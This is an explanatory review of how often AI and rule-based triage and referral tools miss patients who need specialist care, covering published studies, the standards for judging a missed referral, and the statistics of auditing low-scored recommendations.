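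In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight language models suggested professional help after a user disclosed symptoms of depression or anxiety. Referrals rose sharply between no symptoms and mild ones, but the models differed widely in how they responded to more severe symptoms. Telling a model to play a fictional character cut referrals substantially. The study didn't establish who needed a referral, so its results can't show how many were missing. They suggest that a referral rate measured in one context may not hold in another. Both this study and the psychiatric triage study tested existing models without retraining them on responses.

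### Symptom checkers in primary care

Vignettes can't show what happens when real patients use a tool. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of real patients published from 2015 to November 2025. They found four, all of which tested tools built from rules or decision trees. No study of machine learning or generative AI qualified.

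| Country | Standard | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Triage nurse | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 17.2% (151 of 877) |
| United States | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | No emergency recommendation for someone who then went | 12.5% (2 of 16) |
| Netherlands | Nurse on the telephone | Advice not to call a doctor when the nurse advised calling | 11% (14 of 126) |
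| Canada | Physician | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 2% (9 of 581) |

Differences in how the studies defined under-triage could explain much of the range from 2% to 17.2%. The Finnish study reported the highest rate but also a "safe triage" rate of 97.6%, because the researchers counted 130 of the 151 under-triaged patients as safe even though a nurse had judged them more urgent than the tool did. They reviewed the other 21 individually and concluded that the tool hadn't compromised anyone's safety. By the strict Canadian definition, the Finnish rate might have been close to zero.

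Of the 581 patients in the Canadian study, 281 were in emergency departments, so the 2% isn't purely a primary care figure. The tool recognized all 10 emergencies in the study, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 69%.

An under-triage rate calculated over all users will look lower wherever most users have minor complaints. The Dutch app wrongly told 14 of the 126 people in the comparison not to call a doctor, which is 11%. Its sensitivity of 84% implies that only about 88 people needed to call, so it missed roughly 16% of them.

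The American standard has a different weakness, because whether people go to an emergency department depends partly on what the tool told them. If someone needed emergency care but followed the tool's advice to stay at home, that advice would count as correct.

The studies varied in quality. Alamoudi and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers in two of them had adjusted for other differences between patients. In the Dutch study, only 126 of 4,456 respondents had a nurse's assessment to compare with the app's advice. Pooling three of the studies gave an under-triage rate of 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 92%. The reviewers call their pooled estimates exploratory.

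None of the four studies followed patients over time to measure harm, and none compared triage accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, although three had recorded age and sex. That kind of comparison exposed the problem with the cost-based score. The tools followed fixed rules, so the review contains no evidence about learned feedback.

### High scores with urgent cases missing

Several tests from 2026 report a respectable overall score alongside a poor result for the patients who most needed referral.

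In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems. A third were high-risk, meaning the right answer was immediate emergency care. The researchers asked every question twice, in separate conversations, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

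| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Consistent across the two conversations | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8.0% (4 of 50) | 16.0% (8 of 50) | 22.0% (11 of 50) |

In this test the most consistent chatbot was also the safest, so consistency was a useful sign of safety when comparing products. It didn't guarantee safe advice for a particular patient, because the researchers counted two answers as consistent if they would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if both were unsafe.

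High-risk questions probably make up a much larger share of this test than of real use. If one question in 50 were high-risk, an 8% miss rate on those questions would add 0.16 percentage points to the overall under-triage rate.

A similar study of depression in older people, *Large language models for late-life depression*, found under-triage in 10.0% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 22.2% of those from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Both studies tested the chatbots as they were, without letting them learn from the graders' feedback.

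Hospital triage is a starker example. American emergency departments commonly sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) had language models assign the level from patients' notes and vital signs. It used 2,083 past cases and kept a fifth of them for testing.

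One of their measures, range accuracy, counts an answer as correct if it matches the recorded level or is one level more urgent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest range accuracy of any model, 82.5%, but it recognized none of the 33 test patients at level 1. It put 30 of them at level 2 and three at level 3. Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model that the researchers had trained further on past cases, had a slightly lower range accuracy of about 80% but recognized 8 of the 33.

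The 33 patients were about 8% of the test set, so missing every one of them could lower accuracy by only about eight points. The paper is inconsistent about whether these misses lowered range accuracy. Its methods section requires an exact match for level 1, while its results section treats level 2 as acceptable for these patients. If the results section is right, range accuracy counted 30 of the 33 errors as correct.

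Level 2 is still a high-risk category, so most of these patients would not have been last in the queue. Eight of 33 is also a poor result, and the numbers are small. The additional training was done only once, on triage levels already in the records, so it was not a feedback loop.

The same study tested whether models could name the right specialties for a patient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.3% on a measure that required only one correct specialty among three suggestions. The model had also written the reference answers by working backward from each patient's diagnosis, so its score partly measures agreement with its own answers.

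*Dental-TriageBench* compared 19 models with three junior dentists on 246 patients, who needed referral to an average of 2.6 areas of dental care. Gemini 3 Pro beat the dentists on one headline measure, choosing exactly the right set of detailed referrals for 11.8% of patients, compared with their 8.3%. But that measure concealed how often the model missed needed referrals. Averaged across the 22 types of referral, it identified 26.2% of the patients who needed each type, while the dentists identified 43.1%.

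The gap came from complicated patients:

| F1 score by number of areas needed | One area | Five or more areas |
|---|---|---|
| Junior dentists | 0.548 | 0.565 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.586 | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.461 | 0.280 |

Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than the dentists for patients with a single problem but far worse for those with five or more. Its lists were shorter, and the models generally omitted more needed referrals than the dentists did without proposing correspondingly fewer unnecessary ones. Their most common error was leaving out something visible on the X-ray, rather than misreading it.

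The dentists' own recall shows how hard the task was. The cases came from a single clinical setting, and in practice, dentists would also examine the patient. The benchmark tested the models without training them on its cases, so its results are not evidence about learning from feedback.

### Deployed tools with few known misses

Some tools in routine use appear to miss very few patients. Most do one narrow job, such as reading a photograph of the eye, and doctors can check the result against a fairly clear standard.

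*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* evaluated DERM, which assesses images of skin lesions, during its first three months at a hospital department in North West England. DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, when measured against laboratory examination of tissue. It achieved this higher sensitivity partly by flagging more harmless lesions, and its positive predictive value was 46.5%, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists.

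Doctors had already referred all the patients for suspected skin cancer, so the result doesn't cover people whose doctor saw no reason to refer them.

Several tools screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested DAIRET, which Italian diabetes clinics use, on 1,051 patients. DAIRET missed none of the 25 who needed referral. But with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 86%, and the researchers had no confirmed diagnosis for 15 patients the software had classified as negative.

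DAIRET's sensitivity for retinopathy of any severity was only 59.5%. Both results can be acceptable, because patients with mild disease don't need an eye specialist yet and will be screened again a year later. The tool under-refers only if it is expected to detect retinopathy of any severity. Yearly screening also gives it another chance to detect patients it missed, which a recommender in general practice may not have.

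*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* followed a different tool, NaIA-RD, through 22,962 screenings between 2020 and 2023. A general practitioner saw each recommendation and made the decision. The study counted 180 false negatives, less than 1% of screenings, but specialists found no apparent retinopathy in 150 of them and moderate or severe disease in only three. An ophthalmologist who reviewed the single severe case again found no signs of retinopathy in the images.

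But the study counted a false negative only when the software proposed no referral and the general practitioner referred the patient anyway. If both missed the disease, the patient isn't among the 180. The mammography and prescribing experiments suggest that doctors who have just seen a negative result from software may be less likely to find a problem themselves. The 180 are therefore a minimum, and the true number can't be estimated from this count.

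A tool that does well at launch may not keep doing well, because an alert can stop through a technical fault, or a clinic can change its cameras or begin to see different patients. For this reason, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* rechecked Google's eye-screening tool after it had screened about 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Checks of this kind measure whether a tool stays accurate as its surroundings change, but they don't test whether clinicians' responses have trained it to refer less.

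### What the doctors' decisions would have taught

The NaIA-RD study also contains some of the most direct evidence about systems learning from clinicians, although it wasn't designed to test a feedback loop. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which the software had proposed referral but the general practitioner had disagreed, having graded the disease as mild. The ophthalmologist didn't know what either had concluded, and judged that 306 of the patients (93%) should have been referred.

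The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the doctors' rejections were probably right more often in general. But this evidence is about referral itself, whereas the earlier evidence of wrongly rejected recommendations came mainly from drug alerts. If developers had retrained the software on these 328 rejections as though they were correct, they would have been teaching it to miss 306 patients.

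*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* describes models that learned from people's referral decisions once, rather than continually. The models decided whether to authorize a doctor's request for a specialist appointment or send it back for more information. The researchers started with 66,711 requests and removed 18,373 because the 20 untrained gatekeepers who had handled them hadn't followed the written protocols. They trained and tested the models on 45,039 of the remaining decisions.

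That filter used an external standard, unlike Singh and colleagues' capability weights, which depend on agreement with the model.

Even with a written protocol, reviewers often disagreed about the right answer. To create a reference standard, they independently assessed 1,750 further requests and agreed on 79.8% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54. So another reviewer would also have sent back some of the patients a model appears to miss, and would have referred some of those it appears to handle correctly.

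## By what standard can a missed referral be recognised?

The number of missed referrals in the same group of patients can vary widely with the standard used. Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines*, followed 48,715 people in England who saw a family doctor in 2014 or 2015 with a warning sign of cancer, such as a breast lump or rectal bleeding. NICE recommends an urgent referral for all of them, but 29,045 had none on record within 14 days. By the guideline, all 29,045 were missed referrals. Only 1,047 were missed if the standard is a cancer diagnosis within a year. The doctors' sensitivity was 40% by the first standard and 65% by the second.

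Specialists who read the same records would probably have arrived at a third number.

### Counting everyone who meets a guideline

A guideline audit starts from patients' records, not from the recommender's output. The auditor turns the guideline's written criteria into a search, runs it on every registered patient, and checks how many of the patients it finds were proposed for referral by the recommender. Suppose the search finds 240 patients at a clinic, and the recommender proposed referral for 130 of them. Of the other 110, 15 already see the right specialist and 5 have declined to go. That leaves 90 patients with no explanation for the missing referral.

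A hospital system in Texas used this kind of count to evaluate a simple rule-based alert. In *Enhancing Cardiac Rehabilitation Referral at Discharge Using EHR-Based Decision Support*, Albayyaa, Krishna and colleagues (2026) searched the hospital system's records for everyone who qualified for cardiac rehabilitation, for example after a heart attack, bypass surgery or a valve repair. From February 2024, the alert prompted clinicians at discharge to refer these patients or record why not.

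| | Two years before the alert | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 9,769 | 11,525 |
| Reported referral rate | 45.3% | 86.7% |
| Eligible patients without a referral (calculated) | About 5,340 | About 1,530 |

Because the denominator is every eligible patient, the rate, unlike an override rate, would have exposed patients for whom the alert never fired.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The paper reports "CR-related activity", which includes documented reasons for not referring, and doesn't make clear whether the 86.7% includes these too. If it does, some patients were counted as referred when a clinician had recorded that rehabilitation was unsuitable for them. The discussion section calls the improvement "modest" and says clinicians acknowledged many alerts without acting on them, which is hard to reconcile with a near doubling of the referral rate. The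 study also had no comparison group, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the referred patients ever enrolled.

### What a guideline audit gets wrong

A search of medical records can find only what somebody entered in them. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent scan for pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 or over with weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes. Lemanska, Claridge and colleagues (2026), in *Primary care referrals and abdominal imaging in people with new-onset diabetes*, looked for such patients among 92,210 older people with a new diabetes diagnosis and found 1,411 with unexplained weight loss on record. Of these, 26.4% had a recorded referral, 10.0% a recorded scan and 2.8% recorded pancreatic cancer.

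The true number of eligible patients was probably higher. Only 62.4% of the older group had at least two weights on record over the two years around their diagnosis, and doctors need two to calculate a loss. Doctors may also be more likely to record weight loss when they already suspect cancer. In that case the 1,411 would include too many patients whom doctors were going to refer anyway, and 26.4% would be too high.

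Other gaps in the record make referral rates look lower than they are. When Wiering and colleagues added urgent referrals that appeared only in the family doctors' own records, the share of patients referred rose from 40% to 48%. Some of the remaining patients had probably refused a referral or gone into hospital as an emergency.

A guideline may also be poor at identifying who is ill. In England, doctors made nearly 3 million urgent referrals for suspected cancer in 2022–2023, and 93% of those patients had no cancer diagnosis at that time, according to *Advice after urgent suspected cancer referral when cancer is not found*. A patient who meets the criteria should be investigated, even though the investigation may find nothing. Moore (2024), in *Which patients with symptoms should be referred urgently*, criticizes the British guidance for giving too little weight to basic risk factors such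 as age, sex and smoking.

Some patients need a specialist but meet none of the criteria. *Urgent Direct Access to Diagnostic Services for General Practitioners* reports that more than one in five cancer diagnoses follow a non-urgent referral, usually because the symptoms were too vague for any urgent pathway. A recommender that followed the guideline perfectly would pass an audit against it even though it left these patients waiting.

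Doctors' departures from the guideline were partly sensible, because they chose which patients to refer better than chance would. Of the patients they referred urgently, 9.9% were diagnosed with cancer within a year, compared with 3.6% of those they didn't. Their judgment was much less reliable for iron-deficiency anemia. Among unreferred patients with anemia, 9.5% were diagnosed with cancer within a year, almost the same as the average for referred patients. An auditor with limited time could reasonably start with these unreferred anemia patients.

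### Letting a language model apply the guideline

Much of the information needed to apply a guideline appears only in free-text notes, which a search for diagnosis codes would miss. A language model could read the notes instead. *CPGPrompt*, which missed no needed referral in its tests, shows both the appeal of this approach and the difficulty of proving that it works.

The system converts a guideline into a decision tree. It then applies the tree to a patient's notes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache, and logs every answer. People had to check the trees by hand because the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet or mishandled time limits.

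The researchers tested it on 323 invented cases covering headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. Almost all of the cases needed referral, so perfect recall was easy to achieve:

| | Cases needing referral | Cases not needing it | CPGPrompt's precision | Precision of referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 98 | 30 | 82% | 77% |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Prostate cancer | 91 | 5 | 100% | 95% |

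A program that referred everyone would also have had perfect recall on all three guidelines. For headache, a precision of 82% implies that CPGPrompt referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral. It often treated a note that a patient *denied* a symptom as a reason for caution. It did better with prostate cancer, where most of the criteria are numerical test results.

Choosing the right pathway was harder, with 24 possible actions for headache alone. Recall averaged 53% across those actions. The published averages don't show how often the system sent an emergency down a routine pathway. The trees put urgent criteria first and the model tended to stop early, so many of its mistakes were probably in the safer direction.

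Another language model had written the cases from the system's own decision trees, so the test measured how well the system followed those trees on tidy notes that matched them. In an audit of real records, the system might find patients whom a code search overlooks, but someone would have to remove many false alarms.

### Asking specialists to read the record

Specialist reviewers can recognise a patient who needs referral but fits no written rule. They read the records of patients for whom the software proposed no referral and decide whether they would have referred them. In *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, four endocrinologists reviewed only the referrals their own department had received, a method that can't reveal missed referrals.

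Reviewers shouldn't know what the software recommended, because wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that showed this, in which about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the chatbot. The records under review should also include some patients whom the software did refer, because otherwise reviewers would know that it had referred none of them.

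*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a set of reporting guidelines, recommends that researchers state whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the model's results. Many studies leave this out, and only 14 of the 34 covered in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* reported blinding for the reference standard.

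Seeing a model's output doesn't always sway reviewers. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists extracted facts from 893 cancer reports with a language model's draft, and repeated 196 of them without one. Agreement, measured by kappa, differed by an average of only 0.015 between the two conditions. But copying a tumor's size from a report leaves less room for influence than deciding whether a breathless patient needs a cardiologist.

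### How much reviewers disagree

In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had pairs of experienced family doctors review 2,064 randomly chosen consultations from 21 English practices. Each doctor first looked alone for missed chances to make a correct or timely diagnosis. The pair then discussed every case that either had flagged.

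| Rule for counting a missed opportunity | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors flagged it independently | 35 | 1.7% |
| Both agreed after discussion | 89 | 4.3% |
| Second doctor flagged it | 106 | 5.1% |
| First doctor flagged it | 136 | 6.6% |
| Either doctor flagged it | 207 | 10.0% |

The count varies sixfold, although the doctors had the same training and records. Their overall kappa was 0.63, which is higher than in most comparable studies, but it mainly reflects agreement about the many consultations in which nothing had gone wrong. Agreement didn't obviously improve with practice. In the first half of the sessions, both doctors flagged 19.8% of the consultations that either flagged, compared with 13.2% in the second half. The study covered diagnostic errors of all kinds, and only 17 of the 89 agreed cases involved a problem with referral or specialist care.

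The reviewer's profession can also matter. *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department* describes 136 emergency visits on which the first two reviewers, a family doctor and an emergency consultant, did not agree. The family doctor considered 9% of these visits inappropriate, while the three emergency consultants who judged them considered 32%, 40% and 51% inappropriate. A panel of cardiologists and a panel of family doctors might differ just as much about which patients need a cardiologist.

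Written criteria can reduce disagreement about who should be referred. In *Early recognition of post-stroke spasticity*, nurses and physicians used the same decision tree to assess patients for muscle stiffness after a stroke, and they agreed about specialist referral in 85.5% of cases (kappa 0.71).

Experts can agree about a patient's risk but disagree about referral. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From risk classification to clinical action*, asked five experts to assess 20 people with diabetes who might develop foot ulcers. Working independently with an international guideline, the experts all chose the same risk category for each patient. Referral also depends on matters such as self-care and local services, and all five agreed on it for only 11 patients.

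The panel then settled its differences and fixed an answer key before any of the study's five chatbots saw the cases. Two other doctors graded the chatbots' 100 answers against this key without knowing which chatbot had written them, and they agreed about referral every time. Their agreement shows that the key was easy to apply, but it does not show that the key was right. The panel had split three to two on five of the patients, so different experts could have produced a different key.

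Still, the experts' uncertainty doesn't explain most of the chatbots' errors. The panel had split on five patients, and the chatbots departed from the key on referral for only one of them. The experts had been unanimous about the patient who gave the chatbots the most trouble. Four of the five chatbots got some part of that patient's referral wrong, and the errors included under-referral.

### What the record leaves out

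Reviewers see only the notes, and Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues warn that notes often lack the context needed to work out what a clinician was thinking. For example, a doctor may not have recorded that the patient refused a referral. Reviewers therefore need a "can't tell" option, because if they have to answer yes or no, gaps in the notes are counted as evidence about the software.

The record can also contain too much information. Reviewers in that study read at least nine months of notes written after each consultation, and early symptoms look more obvious to someone who already knows the diagnosis. To judge a recommender fairly, reviewers should first see the record only up to the day of the recommendation. They can read the rest after committing to an answer.

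### Waiting for the outcome

An auditor can look for missed referrals in patients' outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of what should have happened. The auditor follows patients without a surfaced referral for a fixed period and counts events such as a new diagnosis, an emergency admission or a death. Wiering and colleagues did this by linking family doctors' records to England's cancer registry. Lemanska and colleagues had no such link, so they may have missed cancers that hospitals found but family doctors never coded.

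The length of follow-up affects how many missed referrals a study counts. A one-year study doesn't count a cancer that doctors find in month 14. The problem is worse for heart failure. With the delays that Hayhoe and colleagues found, a one-year window starting at the first symptom would miss more than half of the diagnoses. Requiring complete follow-up causes a different error. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues included only patients who stayed registered for at least nine months after the consultation, so their sample probably has too few people who died soon afterward.

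Some outcomes are never recorded. Singh and colleagues expect records to be most complete for hospital admissions and deaths, and least complete for gradual decline outside hospital and patient-reported symptoms. Better chronic care is supposed to prevent slow decline, so a check against recorded outcomes is weakest where it matters most to their framework. They want developers to measure how completely the data capture outcomes in each group of patients and to adjust for the gaps. Suppose 20% of the unreferred patients in each of two groups go into hospital, but the clinic's data include 90% of admissions in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates would be 18% and 10%, and the second group would wrongly appear to be doing better.

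### Would referral have helped?

A hospital admission after a missed referral doesn't prove that referral would have prevented it. Comparing referred with unreferred patients doesn't show the effect of referral either, because doctors refer the sicker ones. In Wiering and colleagues' study, referred patients had cancer almost three times as often as unreferred patients, but referral didn't cause the cancer.

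An invented group of 1,000 heart failure patients shows how to correct for this:

| | Severe disease | Mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 160 patients, 48 admitted (30%) | 80 patients, 4 admitted (5%) |
| Not referred | 40 patients, 16 admitted (40%) | 720 patients, 72 admitted (10%) |

Referral helps in both columns, but it looks harmful overall because 21.7% of the referred patients go into hospital (52 of 240), compared with 11.6% of those not referred (88 of 760).

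Singh and colleagues name several methods for such problems. One is inverse probability weighting, which counts each patient as one divided by the probability of the care they received. Doctors referred 80% of severe patients, so each referred severe patient counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people. They referred 10% of mild patients, so each referred mild patient counts as 10. After the same calculation for unreferred patients, the referred and unreferred groups have the same mix of severe and mild disease, and the admission rates become 10% with referral and 16% without.

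Propensity score matching pairs each referred patient with an unreferred one who had about the same estimated chance of referral. G-methods, which include marginal structural models, account for conditions that change over time. For example, a drug started in January may ease a patient's symptoms in March, and those symptoms then affect whether a doctor refers the patient in April.

The main assumption behind all these methods is that the data include everything that influences both referral and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity in the example, the analyst couldn't have calculated the weights and would have been left with the misleading 21.7% and 11.6%. The methods also need some patients of each type to have been referred, because otherwise there is nobody to compare with those who weren't.

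Even a correct analysis gives only an average effect. If the unreferred patients had all been referred, we would expect about 48 admissions among them instead of 88 (30% of 40 patients plus 5% of 720). Referral would therefore have prevented about 40 admissions, but we cannot tell from any record which ones.

### One patient, three answers

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with obesity and chronic lung disease has become more breathless, her ankles are swollen and her pulse is irregular. Her NT-proBNP, a marker of heart strain, is 380 nanograms per liter, and the software does not recommend a referral.

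This is correct by NICE's threshold of 400. Three cardiologists then read her record up to that day without knowing what the software proposed. Two would refer her, partly because obesity tends to lower the marker, while the third would treat her lungs first. A year later the clinic has no hospital admission on file for her, but she moved away after five months, so its records may not show a later admission.

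A combined rule could count an under-referral if a patient met the guideline and had no documented reason for not going, or if most of the blinded reviewers would have referred. A bad outcome would not count by itself, but it would send the earlier part of the record to the reviewers. The entry for this patient would be:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Not met (380, threshold 400) |
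| Specialist review | Refer, by two to one |
| Outcome at 12 months | Unknown; no admission in the first five months |
| Combined | Under-referral, on specialist review alone |

Keeping the separate results lets others recount under-referrals by a different rule. For example, if the clinic required the guideline and the reviewers to agree that a referral was needed, it would record no under-referral for this patient.

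## How can checking low-probability recommendations find missed patients?

To find missed patients, someone has to apply the standard for missed referrals to patients for whom the software proposed nothing. Singh and colleagues suggest starting with the referrals that the software scored too low to show, which they call "low-prior" recommendations. They want developers to periodically bring up some of these and compare them with held-out cases, which are past cases not used in training. They don't say how many to check, how often, or who should look at them.

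Developers can run this check entirely on past records. A clinic can also send a sample of current patients' records to reviewers who aren't treating those patients, or show the treating clinicians some of the hidden referrals.

### Testing on past cases

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 past patients who are well established to have needed a specialist, and the developers didn't use those records in training. They run the current software on each record as it stood at the time. The software shows a referral for 150 of the patients. For another 35, the referral scores just below the threshold, and for the last 15 it scores close to zero. A slightly lower threshold would catch the 35, but the 15 suggest that the software doesn't recognise some type of patient at all. The test puts nobody at risk, and the developers can repeat it after every retraining.

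The usefulness of this test depends heavily on how the clinic established need. If the 200 test patients are those whom clinicians referred and specialists then confirmed, the set leaves out the people everyone overlooked. In Singh and colleagues' hypothetical organization, where clinicians habitually refer too few patients to cardiology, the test set would omit patients who needed cardiology but were never referred. Patients who were diagnosed late, or whom outside reviewers identified, make better test cases. Developers must also avoid adjusting the software until it passes, because after enough rounds the 200 patients effectively become training data.

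In England's diabetic eye screening program, graders, who read photographs of the retina, regularly take tests on images with agreed answers. Taylor and Widdowson (2015), in *The management of grading quality*, warn that a good result shows that a grader knows how to grade, but not how well they grade in live work.

### Drawing an audit sample

In an audit, reviewers outside live care read the records of current patients without a surfaced referral and judge them against the reference standard. The invented cohort of 10,000 has 9,900 such patients, of whom 110 need a specialist. A random sample of 300 from the 9,900 would include, on average, 300 × 110 / 9,900 = 3.3 patients who need a specialist. The chance that it includes none is (1 − 110/9,900)^300, or about 3.5%.

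The software's own scores may help. Suppose that the 1,000 highest-scored of the 9,900 hold 80 of the 110 missed patients, and the other 8,900 hold 30. With 300 records to read, the clinic could divide them in several ways:

| Where the 300 records come from | Missed patients found, on average | Standard error of the estimated number missed (true number 110) |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,900 at random | 3.3 | 59 |
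| Top 1,000 only | 24 | No estimate for the other 8,900 |
| 200 from the top 1,000, 100 from the rest | 16.3 | 54 |
| 100 from the top 1,000, 200 from the rest | 8.7 | 44 |

Sampling only the top 1,000 finds the most people, but it can't find the other 30, the patients the software is most wrong about. A clinic that audited this way every year would keep missing them.

The split of 200 and 100 finds about five times as many patients as a purely random sample, but it estimates the total hardly any better because 100 records have to represent 8,900 people. Reversing the split finds about half as many patients but gives the best estimate in the table. A clinic therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to find patients or to measure how many it is missing.

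This assumes that most missed patients score fairly high. If the 110 missed patients were scattered at random, the top 1,000 records would include only about 11 of them, and reading 200 of those records would find about two. Nobody knows before the first audit whether missed patients tend to score high, so that audit should include a large random sample.

Clinical knowledge can also guide the sampling. Suppose 20 of the 30 low-scored patients belong to a group of 400 whose breathlessness a doctor has attributed to lung disease and who have no heart marker test on record. Reading 100 records from this group would find five of them on average, compared with 0.3 from reading 100 records sampled from all 8,900.

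### Weighting the results

Suppose the clinic chooses 200 patients from the top group and 100 from the rest, and the reviewers find 16 missed patients in the top group and none in the rest. Applying the combined rate of 16 in 300 to all 9,900 patients would be wrong, because the sample has far too many high-scored patients. It would give 528 missed patients and a sensitivity of 15%.

The remedy is again inverse probability weighting, this time using each patient's probability of being sampled. In the top group that probability was 200/1,000, so each sampled patient represents 5. In the rest it was 100/8,900, so each represents 89. The estimate is 16 × 5 + 0 × 89 = 80 missed patients. If specialists have checked all 100 surfaced referrals and confirmed 90, estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 80) = 53%.

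Finding a single missed patient among the 100 low-scored records would have raised the estimate to 169 missed patients and lowered the estimated sensitivity to 35%, compared with a true sensitivity of 45%. The estimated number of missed patients is right on average over many audits, but about 71% of such audits would find no missed patients in the low-scored group and would tend to make the software look better than it is.

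The interval around the estimate has to allow for this. The usual formula, which works from the variation within each sample, treats a group with no finds as if it certainly had no missed patients. It would put sensitivity between 44% and 66%, which is far too precise. A more cautious method calculates a 97.5% interval for each group and adds the limits together, so that the chance of either interval being wrong is at most 5%:

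| | Found | 97.5% interval for the rate | Missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 16 of 200 | 4.3% to 13.4% | 43 to 134 |
| Other 8,900 | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0 to 322 |
| Both | | | 43 to 456 |

Sensitivity is then between 90 / 546 = 16% and 90 / 133 = 68%. A purely random sample of 300 that found three missed patients would give an estimate of 48%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 81%. Both audits would show that the software misses a substantial number of people, but they would be of little use for judging whether it had improved since last year.

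### When the sample finds nobody

If reviewers find no missed patients among n records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no missed patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For a clean random sample of 300, the upper limit is 1%, or 99 of the 9,900. Sensitivity could then be as low as 90 / 189 = 48%, so a spotless audit of 300 records can't rule out that the software misses half of the patients who need a specialist. To show that it misses no more than 10, which would put sensitivity at 90% or better, the clinic would need about 3,000 clean records. (The exact number is somewhat lower, because 3,000 is a large part of 9,900.)

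The rule works only if reviewers recognise every missed patient whose record they check. If they recognise only 30%, then 300 records in which they find no missed patients count as only 90, and the upper limit rises to 3.3%, or 330 people.

### Verification bias

Many evaluations use whatever confirmed cases they have instead of drawing a sample. This causes verification bias, the error from estimating accuracy only from patients whose true condition someone has checked.

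In the cohort, all 100 patients with a surfaced referral see a specialist. Suppose clinicians also refer 150 of the other 9,900 on their own initiative, and 30 of those need it. An analyst who used only these 250 patients would calculate a sensitivity of 90 / 120 = 75% instead of 45%, and a specificity of 120 / 130 = 92% instead of 99.9%. The error in sensitivity is the dangerous one, because it comes from leaving out 80 patients who needed a referral but didn't get one. The count of false negatives for the eye-screening tool NaIA-RD has the same weakness.

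The standard correction takes its name from Begg and Greenes. It uses the checked patients only to estimate how often people with a given result need referral, and then applies those rates to everyone who got that result:

sensitivity = P(need | shown) × P(shown) / [P(need | shown) × P(shown) + P(need | not shown) × P(not shown)]

Here "shown" means that the software displayed a referral recommendation. It did this for 1% of the cohort, and 90% of those patients needed a referral. If a random audit of 300 of the other patients finds three who needed one, the estimated rate of need in that group is 1%, and the estimated sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 48%. Weighting gives the same answer.

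The correction assumes that among patients with the same result, those who were checked are like those who weren't. Patients whom clinicians chose to refer are far from meeting this assumption. Of the 150 they chose, 20% needed a specialist, and using that rate in the formula gives a sensitivity of 4%. The true sensitivity is 45%, but the same 250 patients give an estimate of 75% without the correction and 4% with it. Analysts can apply the formula separately within groups of similar patients, which helps if they have recorded whatever made clinicians refer. Choosing at random which patients to check makes the assumption true by design.

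### Rechecking negative cervical smears

Laboratories that examine cervical smears have faced this problem for decades, because nobody would otherwise look at a negative slide again. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a supervisor or experienced screener at each laboratory to review at least 10% of the cases that its screening staff read as negative. The laboratory must choose cases at random from its whole caseload and include women with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. It must finish the review before it reports those results.

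The mixture of random and higher-risk cases resembles the split between low- and high-scored patients, and a laboratory would need the same weighting to estimate sensitivity from its findings. Some laboratories also use a second test to choose which smears to recheck. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, describes rescreening smears that looked negative in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer. A clinic could similarly review every patient who had a raised heart marker but for whom the system surfaced no referral.

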